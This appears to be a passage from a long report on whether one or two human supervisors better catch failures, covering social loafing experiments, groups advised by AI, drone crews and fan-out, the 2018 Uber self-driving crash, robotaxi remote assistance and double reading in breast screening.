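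Cymek followed this up in two experiments, described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Paired participants who expected to be told only their team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and together the two partners did no better than one person. Pair members who expected individual feedback checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

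A loss of 25% each is not usually enough to wipe out a pair's advantage. Suppose a lone operator finds a share q of the failures and each partner finds 0.75q. If they miss failures independently, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75q)² = 1.5q − 0.5625q²

which is more than q whenever q is below 0.89. A pair of loafers should therefore still beat one person unless that person already finds nearly nine failures in ten. When a pair shows no advantage, either the lone operators were close to perfect, the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to show a modest gain.

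Individual feedback looks like the cheapest remedy for loafing, since it needs no extra staff. But the participants expected it only once, after a short session, and people may take it less seriously when it comes every week. It also requires a record of who checked what. In the simulated plant, each check was recorded as a mouse click, but when people watch a road or a row of instruments, there is no record of what they checked unless a camera tracks their eyes.

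### Checking after someone else

Partners may also check one after the other, and the second often knows what the first found. This saves time but makes the second check less independent. In Cymek's study, second inspectors searched for less time when they saw the first inspector's marks, though a second check still helped.

A robot's marks can weaken people's attention without making them search less. In one experiment, students caught fewer defects on circuit boards when they inspected them after a robot. Reynolds (2023) reports in *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off* that the 42 students had to move a tool over each blurred image to see it clearly, so the researchers knew which parts each student had uncovered. Students who followed the robot uncovered about as much of the boards and searched for about as long as the others. They also felt just as responsible and believed they had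 done well. They seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. A supervisor who counts checks, or asks people whether they tried hard, would miss this loafing.

Hospitals try to keep the second check independent by having two nurses check a medicine separately, without sharing their results. A randomised trial published in March 2026 compared this with a check by one nurse. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared to give medicines in a simulated ward where the researchers had planted errors, such as a wrong dose. The last column below shows what the independence formula predicts from the single nurses' figures.

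| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two | Expected from two if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses came close to the figure for two independent checks. Less experienced nurses did no better with a second check. Their result fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. This was partly because they made less effort when they went first. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they knew a second nurse would follow. Hiding the first result from the second checker protects only the second check, because the first checker still knows that someone else will look.

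The second check also added about five minutes to each set of medicines, in a trial designed to test checking, with no patient waiting. On real wards, where nurses seldom check independently, an earlier study found no significant link between compulsory double checks and fewer errors. Each double check there took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand checks. Checking medicines differs from monitoring an automated system, but these are among the few figures on both what a second check catches and how long it takes.

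### Groups with an AI adviser

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared one person with two people supervising the same language model and measured both accuracy and time. The closest studies use larger groups, give the AI a different role or test only individuals.

An earlier experiment did include pairs. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 American online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's age, criminal record and current charge, along with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that American courts have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The rest formed 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

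| | Individuals | Groups of two or three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with the program when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy was not significant. Groups agreed with the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was right only about 57% of the time, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If groups behaved the same way with a program that was right 90% of the time, they would make more correct decisions than individuals, but they would also accept more of the program's errors, which is a poor result if their job is to catch them.

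One possible reason, based on the chat records, is that some groups used the program to break the tie when members could not agree. "Let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Discussion did have a benefit. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, but in groups the gap was about 2 points. Chiang and colleagues compared six aspects of the decisions, including confidence and fairness, but not how long the decisions took.

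Groups relied less on an AI than individuals did in a small Italian experiment. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 students working individually with six groups of four on 19 logic puzzles. A simulated chatbot offered an answer and an explanation for each puzzle, and 6 of its 19 answers were deliberately wrong. Individuals finished with 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the chatbot. Groups that saw its answer before talking reached 79%, and groups that talked first reached 75%. Groups were also less likely to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one.

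The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. Natali's students each wrote down an answer before they saw the chatbot's, so each group started with several separate opinions. In the American experiment, people saw the program's prediction together with the case. One group member can also prove the answer to a logic puzzle to the others, but nobody can prove that a stranger will commit a crime. With only six groups, chance could account for some of the difference too.

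Natali and colleagues gave everyone three minutes per puzzle, so their experiment cannot show whether groups are slower. A group of four still used twelve minutes of working time per puzzle, four times as much as one person. In the groups that talked first, discussion reduced errors by 16%, and a further minute with the chatbot's advice brought a larger improvement, reducing the remaining errors by 41%.

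An AI can also help a group coordinate its discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups reached the correct decision when a language model guided their discussion, compared with 15 of 46 without it. Nobody was supervising the model, so the result does not show that groups are better at catching a model's mistakes.

Another way to get a second opinion is to combine a person's judgement with an AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. People and models often made different mistakes, which is when a second checker is most useful. But on average, the combinations tested improved little on the better of the two alone. People who received AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. Skitka's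 students had shown the same pattern with a much simpler aid.

People who supervise AI agents may also share blind spots. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents doing tasks for them. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same whether they caught many defects or few. A second person who ran the same tests would probably have been just as reassured. Two people would have had a better chance of finding the defect if they had divided the checking, with each testing something different.

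## Crews controlling uncrewed aircraft

The Reaper, an armed US Air Force drone, has a crew of two who sit side by side in a control station that may be thousands of miles away. The pilot flies the aircraft, handles most of the radio calls and fires the weapons. The sensor operator points the cameras and, after the pilot fires a laser-guided missile, holds the laser on the target until the missile arrives. The Predator, the smaller drone that the Reaper replaced, had the same two roles.

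This is close to the Phantom's division of labour, with some cross-checking added. Both people can see the camera picture, so the sensor operator can object if the pilot is about to attack the wrong vehicle. Weight, the Navy's main worry about a second seat in the 1950s, doesn't matter in a control station on the ground. The main cost is staff. A Reaper can fly for more than 20 hours, so one flight needs several shifts.

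Taking the crew out of the aircraft did not make the crew smaller. Wang, Lewis and Chien wrote in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010) that a Predator needed a crew of three. The third person is usually an intelligence coordinator, who passes information between the crew and analysts elsewhere. The satellite link adds a delay of a second or more between moving the controls and seeing the result, so for many years a separate crew near the runway handled take-offs and landings over a direct radio link.

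To make better use of its pilots, the Air Force introduced a control station in the 2000s that let one pilot fly up to four Predators, each with its own sensor operator. An autopilot could keep a drone circling for hours, but someone still had to watch each camera. An attack or a fault on one aircraft would draw the pilot's attention away from the other three, so the arrangement suited quiet flights best. More recently, Air Force Special Operations Command had a single crew control three Reapers in a demonstration.

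In 2005 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang reported a simulator experiment that tested whether one person could do both crew members' jobs. Thirty-six licensed pilots worked alone, sometimes with one drone and sometimes with two, and each had to steer, search for targets and watch for faults. An autopilot improved performance on all three tasks, and spoken alerts helped with some of them. The experiment included no two-person crews, so it doesn't show how a pair would have done.

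### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle. Researchers devised it for robots on the ground, and it needs only two figures. The neglect time, NT, is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops too far. The interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to put it right. The estimate is

FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes by itself and then needs one minute of attention. The fan-out is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10, because the operator can attend to the other nine in turn before the first needs help again.

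That number is an upper limit, because an operator with N aircraft is busy for a share of time equal to N × IT / (NT + IT), which reaches 100% at ten aircraft in the example. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Under a 70% limit, the operator in the example should have at most seven aircraft.

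The formula also assumes that aircraft never need help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell corrected it by adding the time that an aircraft spends waiting, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft waits one minute on average before the operator turns to it, the fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 5.5 (9 / 2 + 1).

The wait depends on how many aircraft there are. The table uses the same kind of random timing as the queueing example in the opening section. Each aircraft flies on its own for an average of nine minutes, then needs an average of one minute of attention. Unlike in that example, an aircraft that is already waiting cannot send a second request, so the line cannot grow without limit.

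| Aircraft | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 0.4 min | 7.6 |
| 6 | 56% | 0.7 min | 6.2 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 min | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 4.0 |

An operator with four aircraft could take on more, while one with eight already has too many. The limit is about six, well below the ten given by the simple formula.

### Aircraft that nobody noticed

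Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting and found that queues accounted for the smaller part of it. Twelve people, nine with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against enemy air defences. The drones followed a plan, which the operator had to change when threats or targets changed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 such changes and one with 13.

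On average, an aircraft spent 264 seconds in trouble before the operator noticed and 35 seconds in a queue behind another aircraft. The operator then took 82 seconds to work out and send a solution. In typical lapses, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. These lapses increased significantly in the busier sessions.

The results also depended on the software, which had four versions, each used by three people. The first showed a plain table of times and targets, and the second showed a timeline. The third had a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. The fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the fourth version and by up to 67% with the others.

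People with the scheduling advice did badly. They became absorbed in fixing conflicts that the software predicted and lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. According to the corrected formula, they could not handle even the four aircraft they had. Only three people used each version, too few to conclude that this kind of advice is bad in general, but the experiment shows how an aid meant to prevent overload can add to delay.

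A second operator who took half the aircraft would shorten the queue and leave each person with fewer drones to lose track of. One who instead watched all four as a backup might notice a forgotten drone, but the laboratory experiments on shared monitoring suggest that the pair would pay less than twice the attention of a single operator.

Fan-out remains a rough guide. Nobody in this experiment tried more than four aircraft, so estimates above four are extrapolations. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that the older models are too optimistic because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

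### Your aircraft, my aircraft or ours

Two operators controlling a group of drones can each take half, or both can help whichever drone needs it. Air traffic controllers use the first arrangement, with each responsible for a sector of airspace. Call centres use the second, where whoever is free takes the next call.

As in the earlier queueing example, sharing is faster as long as coordination takes no time. The table applies this to two operators and 12 of the drones from the fan-out example. The last row adds the same 20% coordination overhead as before.

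| Arrangement | Mean wait | Mean time from needing help to being back in order |
|---|---|---|
| Six aircraft each | 43 s | 1.72 min |
| All 12 shared | 19 s | 1.31 min |
| All 12 shared, 20% coordination cost | 32 s | 1.74 min |

Sharing cuts the wait by more than half, but a coordination overhead of about a fifth cancels the gain. The better arrangement therefore depends on how much the two people have to talk, which only an experiment can measure.

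The best-known experiments used simulated ground robots instead of aircraft. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes the largest, in which pairs of people used 24 robots to search an office building for victims. Each robot sent back video, and an operator who spotted a victim marked the place on a map. In some pairs each operator controlled 12 robots, and in others the two shared all 24. For half the pairs in each group the robots planned their own routes, and for the rest the operators planned them.

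*A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles* (McDonald, 2010) reports the results for all 60 pairs. Pairs who shared robots found about as many victims as pairs who divided them, with no significant difference. Pairs with automatic route planning found significantly more than pairs without it, so for this task the software mattered more than how the two people were organized. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the pairs who planned routes by hand, gives a slight edge to dividing the robots, since those pairs searched a larger area, though they did not find more victims.

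Wang and colleagues looked more closely at the 30 pairs who shared the 24 robots, none of whom had been told how to organise themselves. Twelve pairs split the robots between them, 11 ran all 24 jointly, and seven switched back and forth or had one person lead and the other assist. Most pairs split the robots when routes were planned by hand, but most did not when the robots planned their own, perhaps because each robot then needed less attention.

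Pairs who controlled the robots jointly found more victims than pairs who split them, and marked the victims' positions more accurately. But eight of the 11 joint pairs also had automatic route planning, compared with three of the 12 split pairs, so the software could explain much of the difference. In a separate comparison that accounted for the software, joint pairs still found more victims per square metre searched. However, the pairs chose their own methods, and more capable pairs may have chosen differently from the rest.

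Sharing also caused confusion. Operators later deleted nearly half of the marks they made when they shared robots, compared with about 16% when each had separate robots. Some deletions were useful corrections, but others removed duplicates left when both partners marked the same victim, work that separate robots would have avoided.

### Less strain, more talk

Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli measured workload and talk in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*. They used the same kind of search with 24 pairs, half of which shared the robots. All the robots planned their own routes, and each pair did three 25-minute sessions. Pairs in the two arrangements again found similar numbers of victims. The figures below are averages per session.

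| | 12 robots each | 24 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time the pair spent talking | 53 s | 178 s |
| Time each operator spent steering robots by hand | 1,167 s | 1,055 s |
| Marks the pair deleted | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Pairs who shared robots talked more than three times as long as pairs with separate robots, about 12% of the session against 4%. The amount varied widely, and some pairs did not talk at all. Among pairs who shared robots, those who talked more made fewer errors, which suggests that they were catching each other's mistakes. Pairs with separate robots showed no such link.

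People who shared also reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, mostly because they felt less effort and frustration. Sharing mainly helped the partner under more strain: the higher of the two partners' scores was significantly lower in pairs who shared, while the lower score hardly differed. Partners who shared also differed more in how many victims each found, so the stronger one was probably taking over some of the other's work. The evidence for a lower workload overall is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats each person's three sessions as if they came from different people.

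The researchers also tried a warning that appeared after an operator had spent 30 seconds on one robot. Among pairs with separate robots, the average time to mark a victim who had come into view was 103 seconds without the warning and 88 with it. When the software automatically switched the operator to another robot, the time rose to 129 seconds, probably because people had to work out again where they were. Neither version changed how many victims the pairs found.

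In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey built a computer simulation from the same data to see when sharing robots helps. They made one operator up to six times slower than the other. The slow operator was busy about three times as long as the partner when they had separate robots, and about one and a half times as long when they shared them. Fewer additional victims also went unnoticed with shared robots.

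They then had one operator loaf by sometimes ignoring the queue for five seconds at a time. When victims were spread evenly, giving each operator separate robots now balanced the work better, because neither could leave tasks for the other. When nearly all the victims appeared in front of one operator's robots, sharing was still better. This qualifies the laboratory findings on social loafing, because a shared pool also protects against uneven demand, and that benefit can outweigh the loafing it encourages.

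### Specialists and generalists

A Reaper crew divides the work by type of task rather than by aircraft. Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, compared the two methods with teams of three. Each team controlled nine simulated vehicles, of which three were scouts, three dropped aid and three were armed. When an unknown contact appeared on the map, a scout had to identify it as friendly or hostile before another vehicle could deal with it. In some sessions each operator controlled all three vehicles of one type, while in others each controlled one of every type and could handle a contact from start to finish.

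*Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) gives the fullest account. The ten teams worked both as specialists and as generalists, and on average they finished contacts sooner as specialists. Specialists did better when contacts arrived at a steady rate, but generalists did better when contacts came in two bursts. During a burst, a specialist scout can keep the other two team members waiting, much as a slow radar operator kept the Phantom's pilot waiting.

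Generalists sent two vehicles to the same contact about 17 times per session, compared with 10 for specialists, even though generalists should have needed each other less. In one case an operator assigned vehicles to four contacts that teammates had already claimed, while another contact was unclaimed and all three of that operator's vehicles were idle. Contacts waited less time for a vehicle in sessions where the team exchanged more messages.

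In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues found a way to get the benefit of those messages without the typing. They had 24 new teams of three work as generalists, with and without displays that showed which contacts someone had already claimed. One display turned a claimed contact white and shrank it, and the other listed the contacts that still needed a vehicle.

| | No extra display | Both displays |
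|---|---|---|
| Mean time to finish a contact | 292 s | 242 s |
| Messages per session | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.8 | 45.9 |

The teams finished 17% sooner and sent less than half as many messages. Most of the messages they stopped sending were reports of what the sender was doing. As in two-seat fighters, the burden of coordination depends partly on the equipment, so results from one control station may not hold for another.

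These experiments used students and other volunteers who had little training and mostly worked with strangers. No experiment tested an operator working alone, so the results can show how to organize a two-person crew but not how much better two people do than one.

### Directing drones from a fighter

Air forces are testing drones that fly alongside a fighter and take orders from its crew. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. The crew gives a drone a task, such as searching an area or attacking a target, and software decides how to fly the drone. This brings back the argument over single-seat fighters, because whoever directs the drones may also have to fly and fight.

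In American tests, crews have controlled drones from both single-seat and two-seat fighters. In July 2025 the Air Force announced an exercise in which the crews of a single-seat F-16C and a two-seat F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. In October 2025 the pilot of a single-seat F-22 used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, over Nevada. The makers of the two aircraft, General Atomics (MQ-20) and Lockheed Martin (F-22), publicised the flight and hope to sell such systems.

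One person in a fighter can therefore give a drone orders that it carries out. These demonstrations did not, however, compare one-seat fighters with two-seat ones. The July exercise could have allowed a comparison, but the Air Force's announcement gave no figures for either crew's workload, delays or errors. Even with those figures, the comparison would have been rough, because the F-16C and F-15E differ in much more than the number of seats.

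In other tests, someone who was not flying controlled the uncrewed aircraft. In November 2024 Lockheed Martin described a flight in which a "battle manager" in an L-39, a two-seat training jet, used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled aircraft. In June 2025 an operator aboard an Australian E-7A, a radar aircraft with a cabin full of consoles, controlled two MQ-28 drones in flight. An operator in a separate aircraft can leave the fighter pilot free to fight, but the two must then coordinate by radio or data link.

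Fan-out gives a sense of how much flying could matter. The people in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator had no aircraft of their own to fly. If a pilot spends a share u of the time on flying and fighting, and performance suffers above 70% busy, the number of drones the pilot can direct is

N = (0.7 − u) × (NT + IT) / IT

In the earlier example, a drone needs one minute of attention after nine minutes alone. If the pilot's own aircraft takes half of the pilot's time, the pilot can direct (0.7 − 0.5) × 10 = 2 drones. A second crew member who does nothing else can direct seven, or five if talking to the pilot takes up 20% of the time. But if better software lets each drone go 29 minutes without help, the lone pilot can direct six, so the case for a second seat depends heavily on how well the drones operate without help. These inputs are invented, and in combat the drones would probably all need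 attention at once, when the pilot had the least to spare.

China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, the J-20S. The state-owned manufacturer, AVIC, has presented it as a fighter for several kinds of mission, including jamming and tactical command. Many analysts infer that the person in the back seat will direct drones, because one pilot would have too much to do. This is plausible and fits the official emphasis on command, but it is an outside interpretation of the design. A second crew member could also handle jamming or long-range strikes, as in older two-seat aircraft.

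## Uber's change from two test-car operators to one

Developers testing self-driving cars on public roads also had to decide how many people should supervise each car. Uber put two operators in the front seats of each test car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one. About five months later, on the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

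The two operators mostly divided the work. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over. The one in the passenger seat, the "event tagger", used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual, such as an odd manoeuvre by the software. The *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, adds that the event tagger also called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base. Both operators could notice the car driving wrongly, so their checks partly overlapped.

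Uber then fitted a tablet to the centre of the dashboard. According to the NTSB's main report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber said that the tablet made tagging simple enough for one person and that the change to one operator let it run more test cars. According to an unnamed source in Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018), Uber also saw one operator as a step from two towards none, and admitted that the change cut costs. Other developers kept the second operator. General Motors' Cruise was still using two in 2019, according to Fortune (2019).

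The remaining operator had to watch both the road and the software, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator now also tagged events, which took only one or two touches of the screen but meant looking away from the road.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph on an 11-mile test loop. The operator had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction.

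| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her unknown again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
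| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; starts a one-second pause | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | Has not braked; does so 0.7 seconds later |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it relabelled the object, so as Herzberg's label changed, it kept treating her as standing still or moving along the next lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

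Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator that the pause had begun. If braking within the software's limit of 0.71 g (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) could still prevent a crash after the pause, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

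The pause used up the last chance to stop. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the pause began, travelling at 43.2 mph, or 63.4 feet per second. The braking needed to stop in that distance is

a = v² / (2d) = 63.4² / (2 × 73) ≈ 27.5 feet per second squared, or 0.85 g

This was beyond the software's limit, but police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Full braking at that instant would have stopped the car just in time. The software instead left the braking to the operator, who did not know that it had done so.

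### What a passenger could have done

For the first 1.7 seconds after the radar detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a curve, and even an attentive driver might not have looked in her direction. The car entered a straight stretch 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead under street lighting. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking.

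A passenger would have had less time than that. The investigators describe no second brake pedal, and the red knob between the seats only switched off the automation. The passenger would therefore have had to notice Herzberg and shout, and the operator would have had to look up, understand and brake. In the crash, the operator steered about one second after looking up and braked at about 1.7 seconds.

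By the same formula, full braking had to begin no later than about 1.1 seconds before impact. If the operator had again taken 1.7 seconds to react, the shout would have had to come at least 2.8 seconds before impact, or within 1.1 seconds of the car entering the straight. Someone already watching that side of the road might have shouted in time, but someone typing on a laptop probably would not have. A shout two seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only from 39 mph to about 34. These estimates are rough, especially because the operator might have reacted faster to a shout.

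A colleague would have had much more time to deal with the operator's phone use. The NTSB found that the operator's account had been streaming a television show throughout the 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened 23 minutes later. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. A colleague could have objected at any of these moments without needing quick reactions. The operator might also have ignored the phone if somebody had been in the next seat.

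That is the stronger argument for a second person in this case, but nobody can tell how much one would have helped. Social loafing might have led both people to watch the road less, or a friendly colleague might have said nothing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Operators worked in pairs for roughly the first half of that period. The investigators do not say how many of the 18 had a colleague beside them, which would help to show whether company prevented phone use.

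### Inattention rather than overload

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, which means watching an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times.

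The investigators also concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away a safeguard. But the extra work did not cause this crash. The operator told investigators that the tablet had been the distraction, but its records showed that it had last been used more than 19 minutes before the crash, and it displayed nothing that needed a response. The problem was that the operator had too little work to hold their attention, and moving the tagging to a second person would have left them with even less.

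Uber could have detected the phone use without a second operator in the car. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company had no safety division for its test cars and no manager whose only job was safety. This weak supervision made a second operator more important, because that person was the only one likely to see a phone in use.

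In the final seconds, the Volvo's own emergency braking might have done more than a second operator. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, separate track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

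### The return to two operators

Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018 with two people in each car. The NTSB describes a clearer division of labour than before. The person in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over when necessary. The passenger tagged events and acted as a second monitor. Both received training in communicating with each other.

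Uber also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Operators could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat and had to take a break after two. The company removed the one-second pause, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and limited tests to a one-mile loop at 25 mph. The investigators thought the second operator and the camera together began to deal with the weak supervision. Because Uber made so many changes at once, even a perfect safety record would not have shown what the second operator contributed.

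The crash cannot show that two operators are safer than one. If Uber had driven equally far under each arrangement and the risk had been the same, a single fatal crash would still have had a 50% chance of happening in the one-operator period. Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A useful comparison would need crashes per mile under each arrangement and how often operators took over in time.

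No published experiment appears to have compared one and two safety operators in a self-driving car, but experiments on lone drivers answer part of the question. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people. Participants took longer to react to the car's request to take over if they had also been doing something else. This supports giving the tagging to a passenger, but does not show whether a passenger helps the driver stay alert or react sooner.

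### Robotaxis in 2026

By 2026 the leading robotaxi companies were removing the last person from the front seats. Uber sold its self-driving division to the truck developer Aurora years ago and now works with the self-driving software company Nuro. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro had tested its newest robotaxi with one operator in the driver's seat since December 2025, then began tests around San Francisco with that seat empty. *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (GeekRadar, 2026) dates the announcement of these tests to 24 November and says that employees will ride first. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars there also appeared to be running without a supervisor on board by August.

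People still help these cars from a distance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this remote assistance works. Aurora (2026) replied that its staff can only advise a truck, and that the truck's software determines whether it can follow the advice safely. Most of the others gave similar answers. At Tesla, a remote operator may drive the car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

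The published delays below come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which compares the replies. They include only the time taken to transmit information, not the time a person needs to look and decide. A dash means the comparison gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
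| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Tesla and Aurora | – | – |

Waymo says in its letter that the full response, from a car's request to the advice, takes "a matter of seconds". That is far too slow to prevent a collision like the one in Tempe, where the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Sending a picture to Waymo's American staff and an answer back would take about 0.3 seconds, leaving 0.9 seconds for a person to understand and respond. The Tempe operator needed about a second just to start steering. Waymo does not expect its staff to prevent collisions and leaves all emergency braking and steering to the car.

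Remote staff therefore have a different job from the passenger in Uber's test cars. They answer questions, such as how to get past an obstacle, and do not watch a particular car or its driver. Like a ground operator helping a lone airline pilot, they must first catch up with what is happening. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule.

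Whether one person can serve 43 cars depends on how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds and staff were kept busy at most 70% of the time, one person could handle 84 requests an hour, or about two per car. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot check for overload. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate.

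Remote assistance can also go wrong when nobody is in a hurry. The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice, which would make the car a check on the remote assistant. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

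## Breast screening with two readers or one reader and AI

Most European breast screening programmes use redundant checking, with two people reading every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Unlike a test-car operator, neither reader has to react within seconds, so the second reader mainly adds staff time and sometimes days of waiting.

Nearly all the scans are normal. In one Swedish programme, two readers found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader may see about 200 scans between cancers. A small tumour is easy to overlook, and a second reader may catch it. American programmes normally use one reader, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a British study.

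### What the second reader adds

Each reader either clears the scan or proposes to recall the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Programmes settle disagreements by arbitration, also called consensus. In Sweden, two radiologists look at the scan again and decide together. In Germany, a single suspicious reading sends the scan to a conference of both readers and a head radiologist. Some British centres review only the disagreements, while others review every proposed recall.

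Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of disagreements between readers in one Northern Irish unit. Staff discussed 815 women and recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer. Recalling all 815 would have sent another 503 women for tests, and clearing them all would have missed the 40 cancers. Arbitration can also dismiss a real cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which women cleared at a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer before their next screening than women cleared by both readers.

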